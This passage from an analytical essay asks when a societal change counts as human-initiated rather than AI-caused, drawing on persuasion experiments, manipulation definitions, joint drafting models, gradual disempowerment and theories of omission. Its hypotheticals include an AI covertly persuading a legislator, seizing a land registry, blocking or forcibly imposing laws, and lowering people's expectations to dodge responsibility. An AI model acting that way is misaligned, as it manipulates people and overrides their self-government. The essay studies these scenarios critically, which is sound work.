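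The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' belief that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This is a problem for the view that a change is ours if we made an informed choice, because a member who has heard dozens of claims can't easily tell whether the AI has informed or misled her. Whether her vote was informed then depends on someone else checking the claims.

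In these results, the effect credited to the AI also depends on what it is compared with. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, 16.5 points more than with human persuaders. Because people were assigned at random, the chance that a human persuader would have failed with someone the AI won over is at least 16.5/48, or about a third. A comparison with no persuader at all would presumably give a higher figure. But these figures are averages over many people, so we can't tell from them whether member 5 would have voted yes without the AI.

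The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. But a law stays in force after the opinions that led to it have faded, so an AI that temporarily shifts an assembly's opinion the day before a vote could cause a lasting change. A gap of some months between the advice and the vote might prevent this, though the study didn't test whether frequent conversations keep the effect going.

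People can also report a new attitude on a survey without giving anything up. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, conversations with AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence, and conversations with canvassers with fundraising experience raised them by 6.6 pence. Still, the participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text about issues in which they had little stake. Legislators hear from colleagues and party leaders they know, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may not be more persuasive than people whom the listener already trusts.

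They also point out that the companies that build the most persuasive systems could influence public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If every widely used AI will argue for abolition or for no change, but not for a cap, the cap's supporters lose a powerful means of persuasion, and the effect may be similar to removing their option from the ballot.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

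Carroll and colleagues found no agreed definition of manipulation, even between humans. They describe the possible definitions using four features.

- Incentives: the AI's training rewards it for changing what people believe, want or do. In a diagram of causes, a path leads from the AI's act through the person to its reward.
- Intent: the AI's behaviour comes from something like reasoning or planning about how influencing the person serves an objective.
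- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the AI is trying to influence her.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off.

Each feature has problems as a test. An AI may have an incentive to influence people and never act on it, and there is no agreed way to measure an AI's intent. But a definition without intent would cover an AI that influenced somebody by accident while trying things at random. A definition that required falsehood would miss cases where someone is influenced by a selection of true statements. If I don't want you to board a plane, I can tell you about real recent crashes. An adviser that mentions only the facts in favour of abolition does much the same.

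The concept of covertness is most useful in the dispute over member 5, whom the AI won over with a story about her late father. Under the scheme Carroll and colleagues suggest, she was persuaded if she knew what the AI was doing and accepted it, and coerced if she knew but did not accept it. If she didn't know, the influence was covert and may have been manipulation. The two citizens who argue about her vote could settle part of their dispute by finding out what she knew and whether she accepted it. They would still have to decide how much she had to know. She may have known she was talking to an AI without knowing that it had picked the story for her or that its training had rewarded it for changing minds.

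An AI can influence people covertly without making an argument. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that preferences often follow behaviour. If so, a member who lets a writing assistant finish her sentences in favour of abolition might come to favour it herself. By contrast, the fully informed committee with the circular preferences knows exactly what the AI is doing. The AI's control over the committee's agenda is not covert, so a ban on manipulation alone would not stop it.

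### Preferences that would have changed anyway

To decide whether an influence harmed someone, we need to know what would have happened to her without it. Comparing her with how she was at the start doesn't tell us this, because people change without any manipulation, and many of those changes are good for them. Penalizing every change would also repeat the flaw of the starting-state baseline in the Sushi environment, by giving the AI a reason to stop people from changing their minds.

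*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a method for predicting how a recommender system, software that picks what to show each user, would shift users' preferences. The method learns from data how preferences develop, so designers can make the prediction before deploying the system. They then compare the predicted shifts with "safe shifts", such as the changes users would have undergone with random recommendations, and penalise the recommender for straying too far from them. In simulations, penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than unpenalised ones.

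The same idea would allow an AI that advises citizens to change their political preferences only about as much as those preferences would have changed without it. This applies the but-for comparison to what people want instead of to the law, and again leaves open what "without" means. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the absence of a recommender means random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. They also ask what to do if users would have become more polarised anyway. An AI that copied this natural shift would have to polarise them too, or at least let them become more polarised.

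Preferences are also hard to observe. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* acknowledges that there is no ground truth for them, and proposes checking whether the model predicts behaviour. But a model can predict behaviour well and still infer the wrong preferences. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, a person's behaviour is not enough to work out both what she wants and how rationally she pursues it. If a member votes for abolition after talking to an AI, she may have come to want it, or she may want what she always did and be mistaken about how to get it.

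Carroll and colleagues object to a stricter approach that would count every intentional influence as manipulation, because it would condemn a tutoring program that chooses maths exercises to improve what students know. Students may also ask for that influence, which suggests consulting people about how they want to change. Franklin and colleagues distinguish a person's preferences about what she prefers, such as wanting to lose a prejudice, from her preferences about how her preferences form. Someone may be glad to change her mind after studying the evidence but object to changing it through flattery, even if she ends up with the same opinion.

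An assembly could use this distinction by deciding, before an AI adviser starts work, which kinds of influence it will accept. Asking members afterwards is less reliable, because an AI that changed their opinions may also have changed how they feel about the change. Asking in advance reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because members who already use AI every day may have got some of their views on acceptable influence from it.

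### Giving people what they ask for

An AI might respect all these limits and still leave people with less control over their future. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue this about systems designed to do what people intend. They define agency as having several worthwhile goals to choose from, now and in the future, and being able to achieve them.

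Mitelut and colleagues start from the fact that people's intentions have causes, and that a powerful AI will be one of those causes. An AI that aims to satisfy intentions can succeed by giving people what they want or by making their wants easier to satisfy. Since the second is often easier, they expect strong optimisation to favour it, even if the AI never seeks power for itself. People might not notice, because psychologists have shown that people can feel in control when they are not.

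Suppose an AI recommends laws to an assembly for thirty years, and the members freely adopt each one. Every law gives them roughly what they wanted at the time but also makes the next decision a little simpler. By the end they have few real alternatives and no wish for more. If we used a test to determine who caused each law, we could attribute all of them to the members and overlook this decline.

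The argument is mostly conceptual. Its central step, that it is easier for an AI to simplify people's wants than to satisfy them, depends on how designers train the AI and how much influence it has. In simulations by Mitelut and colleagues, an AI's recommendations could drastically change the values of simulated humans even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. But these humans were simple learning programs, with no friends, newspapers or opposition parties to counter the AI's influence.

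Their remedy is to score an act's effect on agency separately from how well it satisfies people. A person's agency is the sum of f(g) over all her goals, where f(g) is the value of goal g to her, taking into account how achievable it is. Suppose she has three goals worth 4 each, and a proposed law raises one to 10, leaves one at 4 and makes the last impossible, reducing it to 0. The total rises from 12 to 14, so a simple sum would favour the law. When a goal's value falls, Mitelut and colleagues multiply its new value by a factor ζ to prevent large gains in other goals from outweighing the loss.

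As written, the formula fails in this case. Multiplying 0 by any ζ gives 0, so the total stays at 14 and the law still looks like an improvement. Subtracting a penalty proportional to the loss would work better. With a penalty of 2 for each point lost, the score is 14 − 2 × 4 = 6, below the original 12. This resembles relative reachability, which counts only losses.

Someone also has to supply the values of f. People can often judge how much a goal matters to them, but predicting how a law will affect all their goals decades later is much harder, and Mitelut and colleagues conclude that AI systems must increasingly make these evaluations. They also consider it feasible that AI systems that choose goals for people could be safer than systems that pursue the goals people intend. Such systems might do well by a standard of human welfare, but they would take away people's choice of goals, which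 a rule about human-initiated change is meant to protect.

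## Joint human-AI decisions and the blurring of agency

In the examples so far, the AI mostly acts once and people then decide, but much real drafting goes back and forth. An official asks an AI for a bill, corrects the draft, asks for a better version and corrects that too. By the end, a clause may be the AI's rewording of the official's correction of the AI's first idea, so it is hard to attribute to either of them.

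Definitions of actual causation are hard to apply to such exchanges, because each party's position depends on the other's, so a model of the two can contain a loop. Suppose a commission will back a bill if and only if an AI endorses it, and the AI will endorse it if and only if the commission backs it. Let H = 1 if the commission backs the bill and A = 1 if the AI endorses it. The equations H = A and A = H hold if both support the bill, but they also hold if neither does. The model doesn't determine whether the two support the bill, so nobody can use it to work out what would have happened otherwise. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, exclude models with loops, as Halpern does.

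### Dating the drafts

Here too, giving each draft its own dated variable removes the loop. In an invented example, a commission wants to tax large inheritances at 20%, while the AI helping to draft the bill favours abolishing inheritance, which amounts to a 100% tax. Whenever either of them revises the bill, it moves the rate halfway from the current figure to the one it favours.

1. The commission writes the first draft: H1 = 20.
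2. The AI revises it: A2 = (H1 + 100)/2 = 60.
3. The commission revises that: H3 = (A2 + 20)/2 = 40.
4. The AI revises it again: A4 = (H3 + 100)/2 = 70.

The assembly passes the fourth draft. Every what-if question about the exchange now has an answer.

| What we change | The four drafts | Final rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20, 60, 40, 70 | 70% |
| The AI makes no change at step 2 | 20, 20, 20, 60 | 60% |
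| The commission makes no change at step 3 | 20, 60, 60, 80 | 80% |
| The AI makes no change at step 4 | 20, 60, 40, 40 | 40% |
| The AI makes no change at either step | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20% |
| The commission opens with 60% but still favours 20% later | 60, 80, 50, 75 | 75% |

Suppose the governing party had promised voters a rate of no more than 30%. Neither of the AI's revisions is a but-for cause of the broken promise, since the rate would have been 60% without one and 40% without the other. Without either revision, it would have been 20%. Dating the drafts splits the AI's contribution into two parts that each look unnecessary, so an overseer has to consider all of the AI's revisions together.

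In this example we can divide the result between the AI and the commission. The final rate is 5/8 of the AI's preferred figure plus 3/8 of the commission's (62.5 + 7.5 = 70). But the division depends on who revises the bill last. If the commission had revised it once more, the rate would have been 45% and the AI's weight would have fallen to 5/16.

It also depends on the halfway rule, which makes the contributions add up, though in real revisions they often don't. Suppose the AI adds a ban on the family trusts that people use to avoid the tax, and the commission then exempts farms from the ban. The exemption would have no effect without the ban, which might not have passed without the exemption. Shapley values would still give each party a share, even though no part of the result comes from one party alone.

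We also can't tell from the dated model who initiated the 70% tax. The commission moved first, but its opening figure hardly mattered. If it had opened with 60% instead of 20%, the result would have been only five points higher. If the exchange went on for many rounds, the drafts would end up alternating between about 47% and 73%, whatever the opening figure. Whoever builds the model also chooses where it starts. If the commission took up inheritance because of a report that the AI wrote last spring, the AI is the first mover in a model that starts with the report.

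Finally, the equations assume that the commission still favours 20% at step 3. People who have spent weeks on drafts at 60% or 70% may come to regard 50% as moderate. A modeller can index the commission's preferences by time, as well as its drafts, but then has to decide whether a preference formed during the exchange is the commission's own.

### Comparing the team with people working alone

Qi and colleagues avoid dividing the work by comparing the whole human-AI system with people deciding alone. In their main setup, an AI decides a case if it is confident and passes the case to a person if it is not. The blame for introducing this system is

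γ × max(0, P(error with the AI) − P(error with people alone))

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the blame if the AI makes decisions cheaper.

For each error, they ask whether a person deciding alone would also have made it. If not, the error was avoidable, and they assign responsibility to the AI and whoever designed its mechanism for asking for help. If the person would have made it too, the error was inevitable, and responsibility depends on whether the AI asked for help. If it did, the person who decided is responsible. If it didn't, the AI and its designers are responsible, even though asking would not have prevented the error.

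In their first case study, Qi and colleagues used school essays that two people had each graded. They replaced one grader with the language model GPT-4 and added its score to the remaining human's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the new totals' agreement with the correct scores was 0.478. They took the shortfall, 0.522, as the system's degree of blame. This figure doesn't separate GPT-4's mistakes from the human grader's. It also isn't the difference in error probabilities that their own formula requires.

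The second study used 5,863 chest X-rays, some from patients with pneumonia. A weaker image-recognition program stood in for the AI and a stronger one for the doctor, so no doctors took part. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.896 for the stand-in doctor alone and 0.831 for the two programs as a team. Qi and colleagues sorted the team's errors as follows.

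| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, and the AI asked for help | 2 | The human |
| Inevitable, and the AI did not ask | 83 | The AI and the designers |
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and the designers |

The AI and its designers are therefore responsible for 156 of the 158 errors. Under a but-for test with people alone as the alternative, they would be responsible for only the 73 avoidable ones. They are responsible for the other 83 because of a standard of conduct that requires an AI to always consider whether asking a human might help.

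Qi and colleagues defend this use of standards by criticising the alternatives. They object that methods based on actual causality and Shapley values assign more blame to agents who contribute more to a task, which may not match our intuitions about teamwork, and that these methods use real-world probabilities instead of the knowledge an AI ought to have. The second objection seems overstated, because Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame can already use the beliefs an agent should have had. The first matters when people ask who is to blame for an error, but it matters less when they ask who changed a law, because then they want to know who contributed most, whether or not anyone deserves blame.

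Still, the distinction between asking and not asking could be useful in government. Suppose an AI administers an inheritance act that doesn't mention farms. If the AI asks the assembly and the members exempt farms, the exemption is theirs. If the AI exempts farms without asking, the exemption belongs to the AI and its designers, even if the members would have chosen the same. This agrees with the verdict on the AI that seized the land registry a week before the vote.

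An AI could exploit such a rule by asking about everything. Members who receive 500 questions a day will approve most of the AI's suggestions unread, and the rule would count each approval as a human decision. The scheme also has a gap. The human reviewer sees the AI's answer along with the case, so a bad suggestion could lead her into an error she would have avoided alone. The scheme treats avoidable errors as the AI's decisions, but here a person made the decision after taking the AI's advice. Qi and colleagues leave decisions made in sequence to future research.

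### How people judge a shared task

Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024), in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, studied a simple sequential task in which a human and an AI share the driving of a car. The car must cross an 8-by-8 grid to reach the human's workplace in time. The human knows which roads are closed and the AI has information about traffic, but neither has information about accidents. At a random moment, the AI prompts the human to decide who drives the rest of the way.

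Fifty participants watched 16 trips, all of which failed, and rated from 0 to 100 how responsible the human and the AI were. The trips came in pairs that looked the same, but in one trip the car would have arrived on time if the human had decided differently about who should drive. In the other, it would have been late either way.

Participants rated the human 6.5 points more responsible on average when the other decision would have succeeded, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero. They also rated the human more responsible when the decision was wrong given what the human knew at the time. They rated the AI equally responsible whether the human had decided well or badly.

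Tsirtsis and colleagues then compared ways of predicting the average rating for each trip. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Prediction based on | Human's rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent driving | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| What would have happened otherwise | 0.83 | 0.64 |

The second row's prediction for the human also accounts for how expected the other decision was. The prediction for the AI combines the chance of success without the AI's help with the human's predicted rating. So participants seem to have judged the human by what a different choice would have changed, and the AI by how much of the driving it did. But participants differed a lot. For 21 of the 50, time spent driving was the best predictor even of ratings of the human, and ratings of the AI varied little from trip to trip.

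If citizens judged laws in the same way, they would judge the members' responsibility by whether the members could have decided otherwise, and the AI's by how much of the text it wrote. Both measures could be high for the same law. But the experiment is very different from legislation, because control of the car changes hands at most once and the human alone decides whether it does. Carro and Lagnado's 2026 experiments on the bank-hacking story also involve only one instruction and one response, so they don't show how people would judge a draft that passed back and forth ten times.

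### The AI as part of a person's thinking

Another approach denies that a joint decision involves two separate parties. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can include things outside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes facts in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, just as other people believe things they aren't currently recalling. They count the notebook as part of his mind because it is always available and easy to use, and he trusts it without checking.

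Clark writes in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems that mix biological and non-biological parts, and that recognising this should change how we see the threats and promises of AI.

If the AI is part of the official's mind, then the bill they draft together is hers and the change is human-initiated. So would be nearly every change that people make with the help of an AI they use constantly. Automatic trust is one of the things that made Otto's notebook part of his mind, so the label would apply most readily to people who no longer check what the AI tells them, even though their choices are the hardest to call informed.

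An AI also differs from a notebook. Otto wrote his notebook himself, but the assembly's members didn't write the AI, and its answers may lean toward a particular tax rate. All 11 members may use the same AI, so one system would be part of 11 minds. If its developer changes the system and the members' opinions shift, we could say that the members changed their minds, but the extended-mind view seems to make the developer's act worse, since the developer altered part of their minds without asking them. A defender of the view could therefore still object to an AI's influence as tampering, though not as outside interference.

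A related approach, distributed cognition, studies more than the individual. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, a paper about advanced learners, explains that the approach examines how people, tools and established practices coordinate intellectual work. This suits the four drafts well, but describing how the work was coordinated doesn't establish whose law resulted.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, call a process "midtended" if it falls between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend beyond the person. An example might be a sentence that an official begins, an AI completes and the official accepts. Adopting this category would mean giving up the two-way split between human-initiated and AI-caused changes, and rule-makers would then need to specify whether midtended changes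 are allowed.

### The human and the AI as one group

The initiator may be the team. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List draws on a theory he developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit, which holds that some organised groups are agents in their own right. On this account, an agent represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on those goals in light of its representations. List argues that firms, courts and states meet these conditions. Economists, for example, explain a firm's behaviour by its aim of making profits. If we can't explain a group's behaviour without attributing goals to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has them.

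List says that people can work together without forming a group agent. When workers go on strike or villagers build something for common use, the agents are still the individuals. By this standard, the commission and the AI in the four-step example are probably not a group agent. Neither wanted the 70% rate, but their two preferences and the halfway rule fully explain it. A permanent drafting office would be a better candidate if it kept pursuing the same policy for years while its staff changed and the AI's developer replaced the AI.

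If such an office started a change, the initiator would be the office itself, not a person or an AI. On List's view a state is also a non-human agent, and people already call a law their own when it comes from an organisation made up of people. A rule would then have to specify how much of the organisation's work an AI may do before the change no longer counts as human-initiated, and the theory of group agency doesn't give an amount.

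Philosophers have only begun to discuss groups that include both humans and AIs. David Storrs-Fox opened the 2025 University of Oxford conference *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* by asking whether a mixed human-AI group agent can be blameworthy. A related dispute concerns who should be liable when an AI that acts on its own does harm. List thinks regulators should allow such systems in high-stakes settings only if designers make them capable of moral agency or if somebody has agreed to take on the liability. A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that the demand for moral AI is too onerous, and that agreements to transfer liability work only if there is already an independent reason to hold the group that accepts it responsible. On this view, an assembly could not make a law its own just by signing a statement that it accepts responsibility for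 whatever an AI drafts.

Others doubt that an AI can initiate anything. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who regards the actions of such machines as collaborations in which humans "initiate, supervise, and manage" what the machines do. On this view, any change that began with a human request would be human-initiated. List replies that the capacity for initiative is a matter of degree and depends on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are. A military drone ordered to watch a coastline for months and respond to threats nobody listed in advance can take initiatives even though a person sent it. Similarly, an AI with a general instruction to reduce inequality can take the initiative in deciding to abolish inheritance.

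List also proposes that an agent controls an action if a different intention would have led to a different action. He applies this test to an agent's own actions, but we can extend it to the shared draft by changing what each party favours throughout. If the commission had favoured 60% instead of 20%, the final rate would have been 85% instead of 70%. If the AI had favoured 60% instead of 100%, the rate would have been 45%. Both had some control, but the AI had more. This is more useful to know than that the commission spoke first.

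### Delegations that add up

A whole society can drift as the four drafts did. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity could lose influence over its future without any AI seizing power. They argue that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to take some account of what they want. If AI can do the work, that dependence weakens.

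Each step towards this outcome can be reasonable. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide. States face similar pressure from rivals. Politicians may ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says, while formally keeping the final decision. Fewer people learn skills that they expect AI to take over, so people become less able to do the work themselves. Kulveit and colleagues stress that none of this requires anyone to plan it, and that the process can continue while every AI follows its instructions.

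They also doubt that one part of society can protect another. If AI replaces most workers and the state supports them, these people depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer relies on taxes from their work. The attempt to solve an economic problem has then weakened citizens politically.

A simple model, which is not theirs, shows why this is hard for theories of causation. Suppose a country has 100 public offices and can change course only while at least 20 of them have staff who could work without AI. Each office finds that AI does its work better, and all 100 let their trained staff go. No single office is a but-for cause of the country losing its ability to change course, because the country would have lost it even if that office had kept its staff. An office would be decisive only if 19 others had kept their staff, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/20.

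The view that a free choice makes a change ours does not settle the matter either. Each office chose freely and knew what the choice would mean for its own work, but nobody chose the combined effect. People started the change without choosing it, so it meets only half of the definition of a human-initiated change. A rule that restricts only what AI systems do would forbid nothing here, because the AI did the work the offices gave it.

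The likelihood of such a drift is disputed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating technology as the main driver of history and people as onlookers. He says they include feedback that worsens the risks but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protests, strikes and new political movements. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have more recently gone on strike over AI. He also expects different outcomes in the United States, the European Union and China, whose institutions differ, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is "global and permanent".

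Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. The metaphor supports calling the resulting changes human-initiated, but it fits less well when everyone goes through because each person fears being left behind by the others.

The criticism shows that the drift is not inevitable, and that a forecast needs to explain who would oppose the drift and how. But Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect weak opposition. Competitors displace those who hold back, and a state with AI surveillance may be able to stop protests before they grow. Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Neither side has data to settle the question, and Jedlička offers his historical parallels only as guides to what might happen.

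If a society argues openly about how much to delegate, and one side wins, the result looks much more like something people chose. If nobody objects, people may have accepted the total change or may never have seen it. The commission in the four-step example could find out which by comparing the final draft with its own original request instead of with the previous draft. A country could vote every few years on how much of its government AI should run. In the model with 100 offices, it would have to hold that vote before the 81st office let its staff go, because after that a vote to change course couldn't be carried out.

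## Changes an AI could have prevented, or would have forced

An AI that runs most of a country's public offices could stop almost any law simply by not carrying it out. Suppose that such an AI has had nothing to do with the inheritance law. It gave no advice and wrote no draft, and the members proposed and passed the law by themselves. Let V = 1 if the assembly votes for the law and B = 1 if the AI blocks it. Then

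L = V × (1 − B)

The assembly votes for the law (V = 1), the AI does not block it (B = 0), and the law passes (L = 1). If the AI had blocked it (B = 1), it would not have passed (L = 0). The AI's failure to block the law is therefore a but-for cause of it, with a degree of responsibility of 1, and the same is true of every other law the assembly passes. If the AI could also impose its own laws, every old law still in force would depend on the AI not replacing it.

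Under this test, an AI with a rule against causing societal change would have to block the inheritance law and every other reform, which is the kind of interference the rule was meant to prevent.

### The plant that nobody watered

Philosophers have the same problem with ordinary omissions. In an example from McGrath's *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory* (2002), Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and it dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, doesn't water it either. The plant would have lived if either man had watered it, yet most people think only Barry's omission caused its death. It is hard to see how a promise could make a causal difference. So it seems that omissions either never cause anything or cause far more than people ordinarily think.

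Lewis suggested accepting the larger number of causes. On his view, Carlos's omission is a cause too, but mentioning it would usually be irrelevant or misleading. McGrath objects that people sincerely deny that the omission was a cause, rather than just leaving it out, and don't change their minds when somebody points out that Carlos could have saved the plant. The philosopher Helen Beebee holds instead that omissions cause nothing but can help explain an event, and that people confuse explaining with causing. McGrath answers that Carlos's omission would then explain the death just as well as Barry's does, so the same confusion should lead people to blame both.

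Neither view helps to tell the societal changes people initiated from those an AI caused. On Lewis's view, the AI is a cause of every law it could have stopped. On Beebee's view, the AI causes nothing by not acting, even if its job was to protect the assembly and it let a coup succeed.

McGrath proposes that an omission is a cause if the missing act would have prevented the outcome and some standard makes it normal for that act to have prevented it. By "normal" she means what is supposed to happen, which may not be what usually happens. The standard can come from a promise, a machine's purpose, or a habit. On this account, an alarm clock that fails to ring causes its owner to be late. If Alan hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant and forgets once, his omission causes its death, although he had no duty to water it.

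The notion covers promises, alarm clocks and the April rain, which may seem too broad for a theory of causation. McGrath compares it to correctness, which is a single notion even though it applies to chess moves and quiz answers by different standards. Others say that norms affect only which alternatives people think about, not what caused what. On that view the AI is still a cause of every law, so the original problem remains.

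### What people expect of the AI

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, adds normality to the Halpern–Pearl definition. In one of his examples, a hospital has 100 doctors. The doctor assigned to a patient forgets to treat him, and the patient is still ill the next day, though any of the other 99 could have treated him. Halpern gives each possible situation a rank, which is higher for less normal situations:

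- Rank 0: no doctor is assigned to the patient and nobody treats him.
- Rank 1: a doctor is assigned to him and treats him.
- Rank 2: a doctor is assigned to him and nobody treats him.
- Rank 3: a doctor is assigned to him and a different doctor treats him.

What happened has rank 2, so we may use only alternatives of rank 2 or lower to show that something is a cause. The assigned doctor's omission is a cause because treatment by him has rank 1, but the other 99 omissions are not, because treatment by anyone else has rank 3.

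We can rank the AI's options in the same way. If its default is not to interfere, an assembly that passes nothing might have rank 0, a law that the AI leaves alone rank 1, and a law that it blocks rank 2. What happened has rank 1, so we may compare it with the members rejecting the law but not with the AI blocking it. The vote is therefore a cause, and the AI's inaction is not. Now suppose the constitution requires the AI to block any law that takes property without compensation, and the inheritance law does so. Blocking it now has rank 1 and leaving it alone has rank 2, which makes the AI's inaction a cause. The two cases have the same events and the same equation for L, and differ only in the AI's job.

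In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock show that such rankings can represent four rival views of omissions. In their example, a homeowner's flowers die in hot weather because a neighbour doesn't water them. The equation for this example has the same form as the law's. A cause gets a higher grade if the alternative that reveals its effect is more normal. The table applies the four views to the AI.

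| View of omissions | How normal it would be for the AI to block the law | The AI's inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes (Beebee, Moore) | Less normal than what happened | Not a cause |
| Always causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | About as normal as the members voting no | As much a cause as the vote |
| Secondary causes (Dowe, Hall) | At least as normal as what happened, but less normal than the members voting no | A lesser cause than the vote |
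| Depends on norms (McGrath) | Depends on what the AI is supposed to do | A cause only if it was supposed to block the law |

Halpern and Hitchcock say that we might count the neighbour's failure to water the flowers as a cause, even if she had promised nothing, if she saw them wilting, knew how much the owner loved them and could easily have watered them. Unlike Carlos, a very powerful AI would nearly always know what was happening and could nearly always step in with little effort. People may therefore expect more of an AI the more it can do, unless there is a rule against doing so.

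Some evidence suggests that such a rule would affect people's judgements. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant take the last two pens from a receptionist's desk, and the receptionist then can't write down an important message. Only assistants are allowed to take pens. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the claim that the assistant did. Other researchers repeated the experiment with a scale from 1 to 7. When they changed the story so that the professor was also allowed to take a pen, his rating fell from 4.05 to 3.0 and the assistant's rose from 2.51 to 3.53, although she had done nothing different. These were judgements about acts, but if people judge omissions similarly, an AI ordered to stay out of politics would get less credit for a law, and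 the members would get more.

The AI's default has to come from a rule that we can apply without first deciding what caused what, such as "do not block laws that the assembly has passed". This excludes the rule "don't cause societal change". *Graded Causation and Defaults* points out that if the norm in the pen story were "don't cause problems", we could not tell who had broken it until we had decided who caused the problem.

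Even a clear rule against blocking reforms may not keep an AI's inaction from being a cause. On McGrath's account, it is enough that one standard makes blocking normal, whatever other standards imply. Suppose the AI has broken its rule for years by blocking every tax reform, and then lets one through. Its habit is now a standard, like Alan's weekly hike, so its inaction is a cause of the reform. An AI could also try to make itself less of a cause by lowering people's expectations. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would treat a neighbour with a reputation for unreliability as less of a cause of the flowers' death, and the homeowner who chose her as more of one, though she may be no less to blame.

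Whether an AI acts or merely fails to act also depends partly on procedure. If laws take effect unless the AI objects, it can let one pass by doing nothing, but if every law needs its signature, it has to act. In a similar case from McGrath, a husband signs a form telling doctors not to restart his wife's heart. He acts, yet we would say that he allowed her to die. The AI has the same power under both procedures, so a rule should treat them alike.

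This assumes that the AI could certainly have stopped the law. A weaker AI might only have reduced the law's chance of passing from 80% to 20% by arguing against it. Criminal courts face the same uncertainty when they ask whether a missing act would have prevented a harm. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) explores whether they should accept less than practical certainty, or ask whether the omission increased a risk or deprived someone of a chance. This AI's silence would not count as a cause if an overseer required practical certainty, but it would if a lost chance were enough and the AI was supposed to object.

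### An AI that would have forced the change

Now suppose that the AI wants inheritance abolished and will impose the law if the assembly rejects it. Let P = 1 if the AI imposes it. The equations are:

- P = 1 − V
- L = max(V, P)

The members know nothing of this plan and vote for the law, so V = 1, P = 0 and L = 1.

The case resembles one that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. A man called Black wants Jones to do something, and will make him do it if Jones seems about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is morally responsible for his act even though he could not have done otherwise.

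This case has the same equations as the case of the two drafts, with the members' vote in place of the AI's draft and the AI in place of the waiting commission, so the verdicts are the same. By the but-for test, the vote did not cause the law, because the law passes with or without it. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, which lets us hold P at 0, the vote is a cause and the AI's readiness is not.

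The Halpern–Pearl verdict seems right as an account of what happened, because the members made the law for their own reasons. Unlike Jones, they could have acted differently, by voting no, but inheritance would have ended anyway. In a closer copy of Frankfurt's case, the AI would have manipulated any member who leaned towards no, so even the vote could not have gone differently.

Whether the members' vote counts as a cause of their law also depends on whether people regard the AI's readiness to overrule them as normal. It would be strange for the members to refuse and the AI to do nothing, despite its plan. The version of the definition in *Graded Causation and Defaults* lets us instead consider a world in which the AI was never on standby. That world is normal enough to use if an AI ready to overrule the assembly is an aberration. If such an AI has stood by for a century, a world without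 it may no longer be normal enough, and the vote may then stop counting as a cause of the law.

Frankfurt's conclusion is less convincing when people do nothing. Suppose the inheritance law is already in force and the assembly never tries to repeal it, but the AI would have blocked a repeal. It seems odd to hold the members responsible for the law's survival when they could not have ended it. *Causation and Responsibility for Omissions* discusses why people seem to be responsible for some outcomes of their acts that they could not have prevented, but not for the outcomes of similar omissions. It rejects the explanation that the acts are causes and the omissions are not. The Halpern–Pearl calculation doesn't support that explanation either. If we hold fixed that the AI blocked nothing and suppose that the assembly voted for repeal, the law ends, so the assembly's inaction is a cause of its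 survival.

It also matters that the members don't know the AI would impose the law. If they knew, some might vote yes because resistance seemed pointless. The AI's readiness to impose the law would then be a cause of those votes, even though the AI had done nothing.

### Power held in reserve

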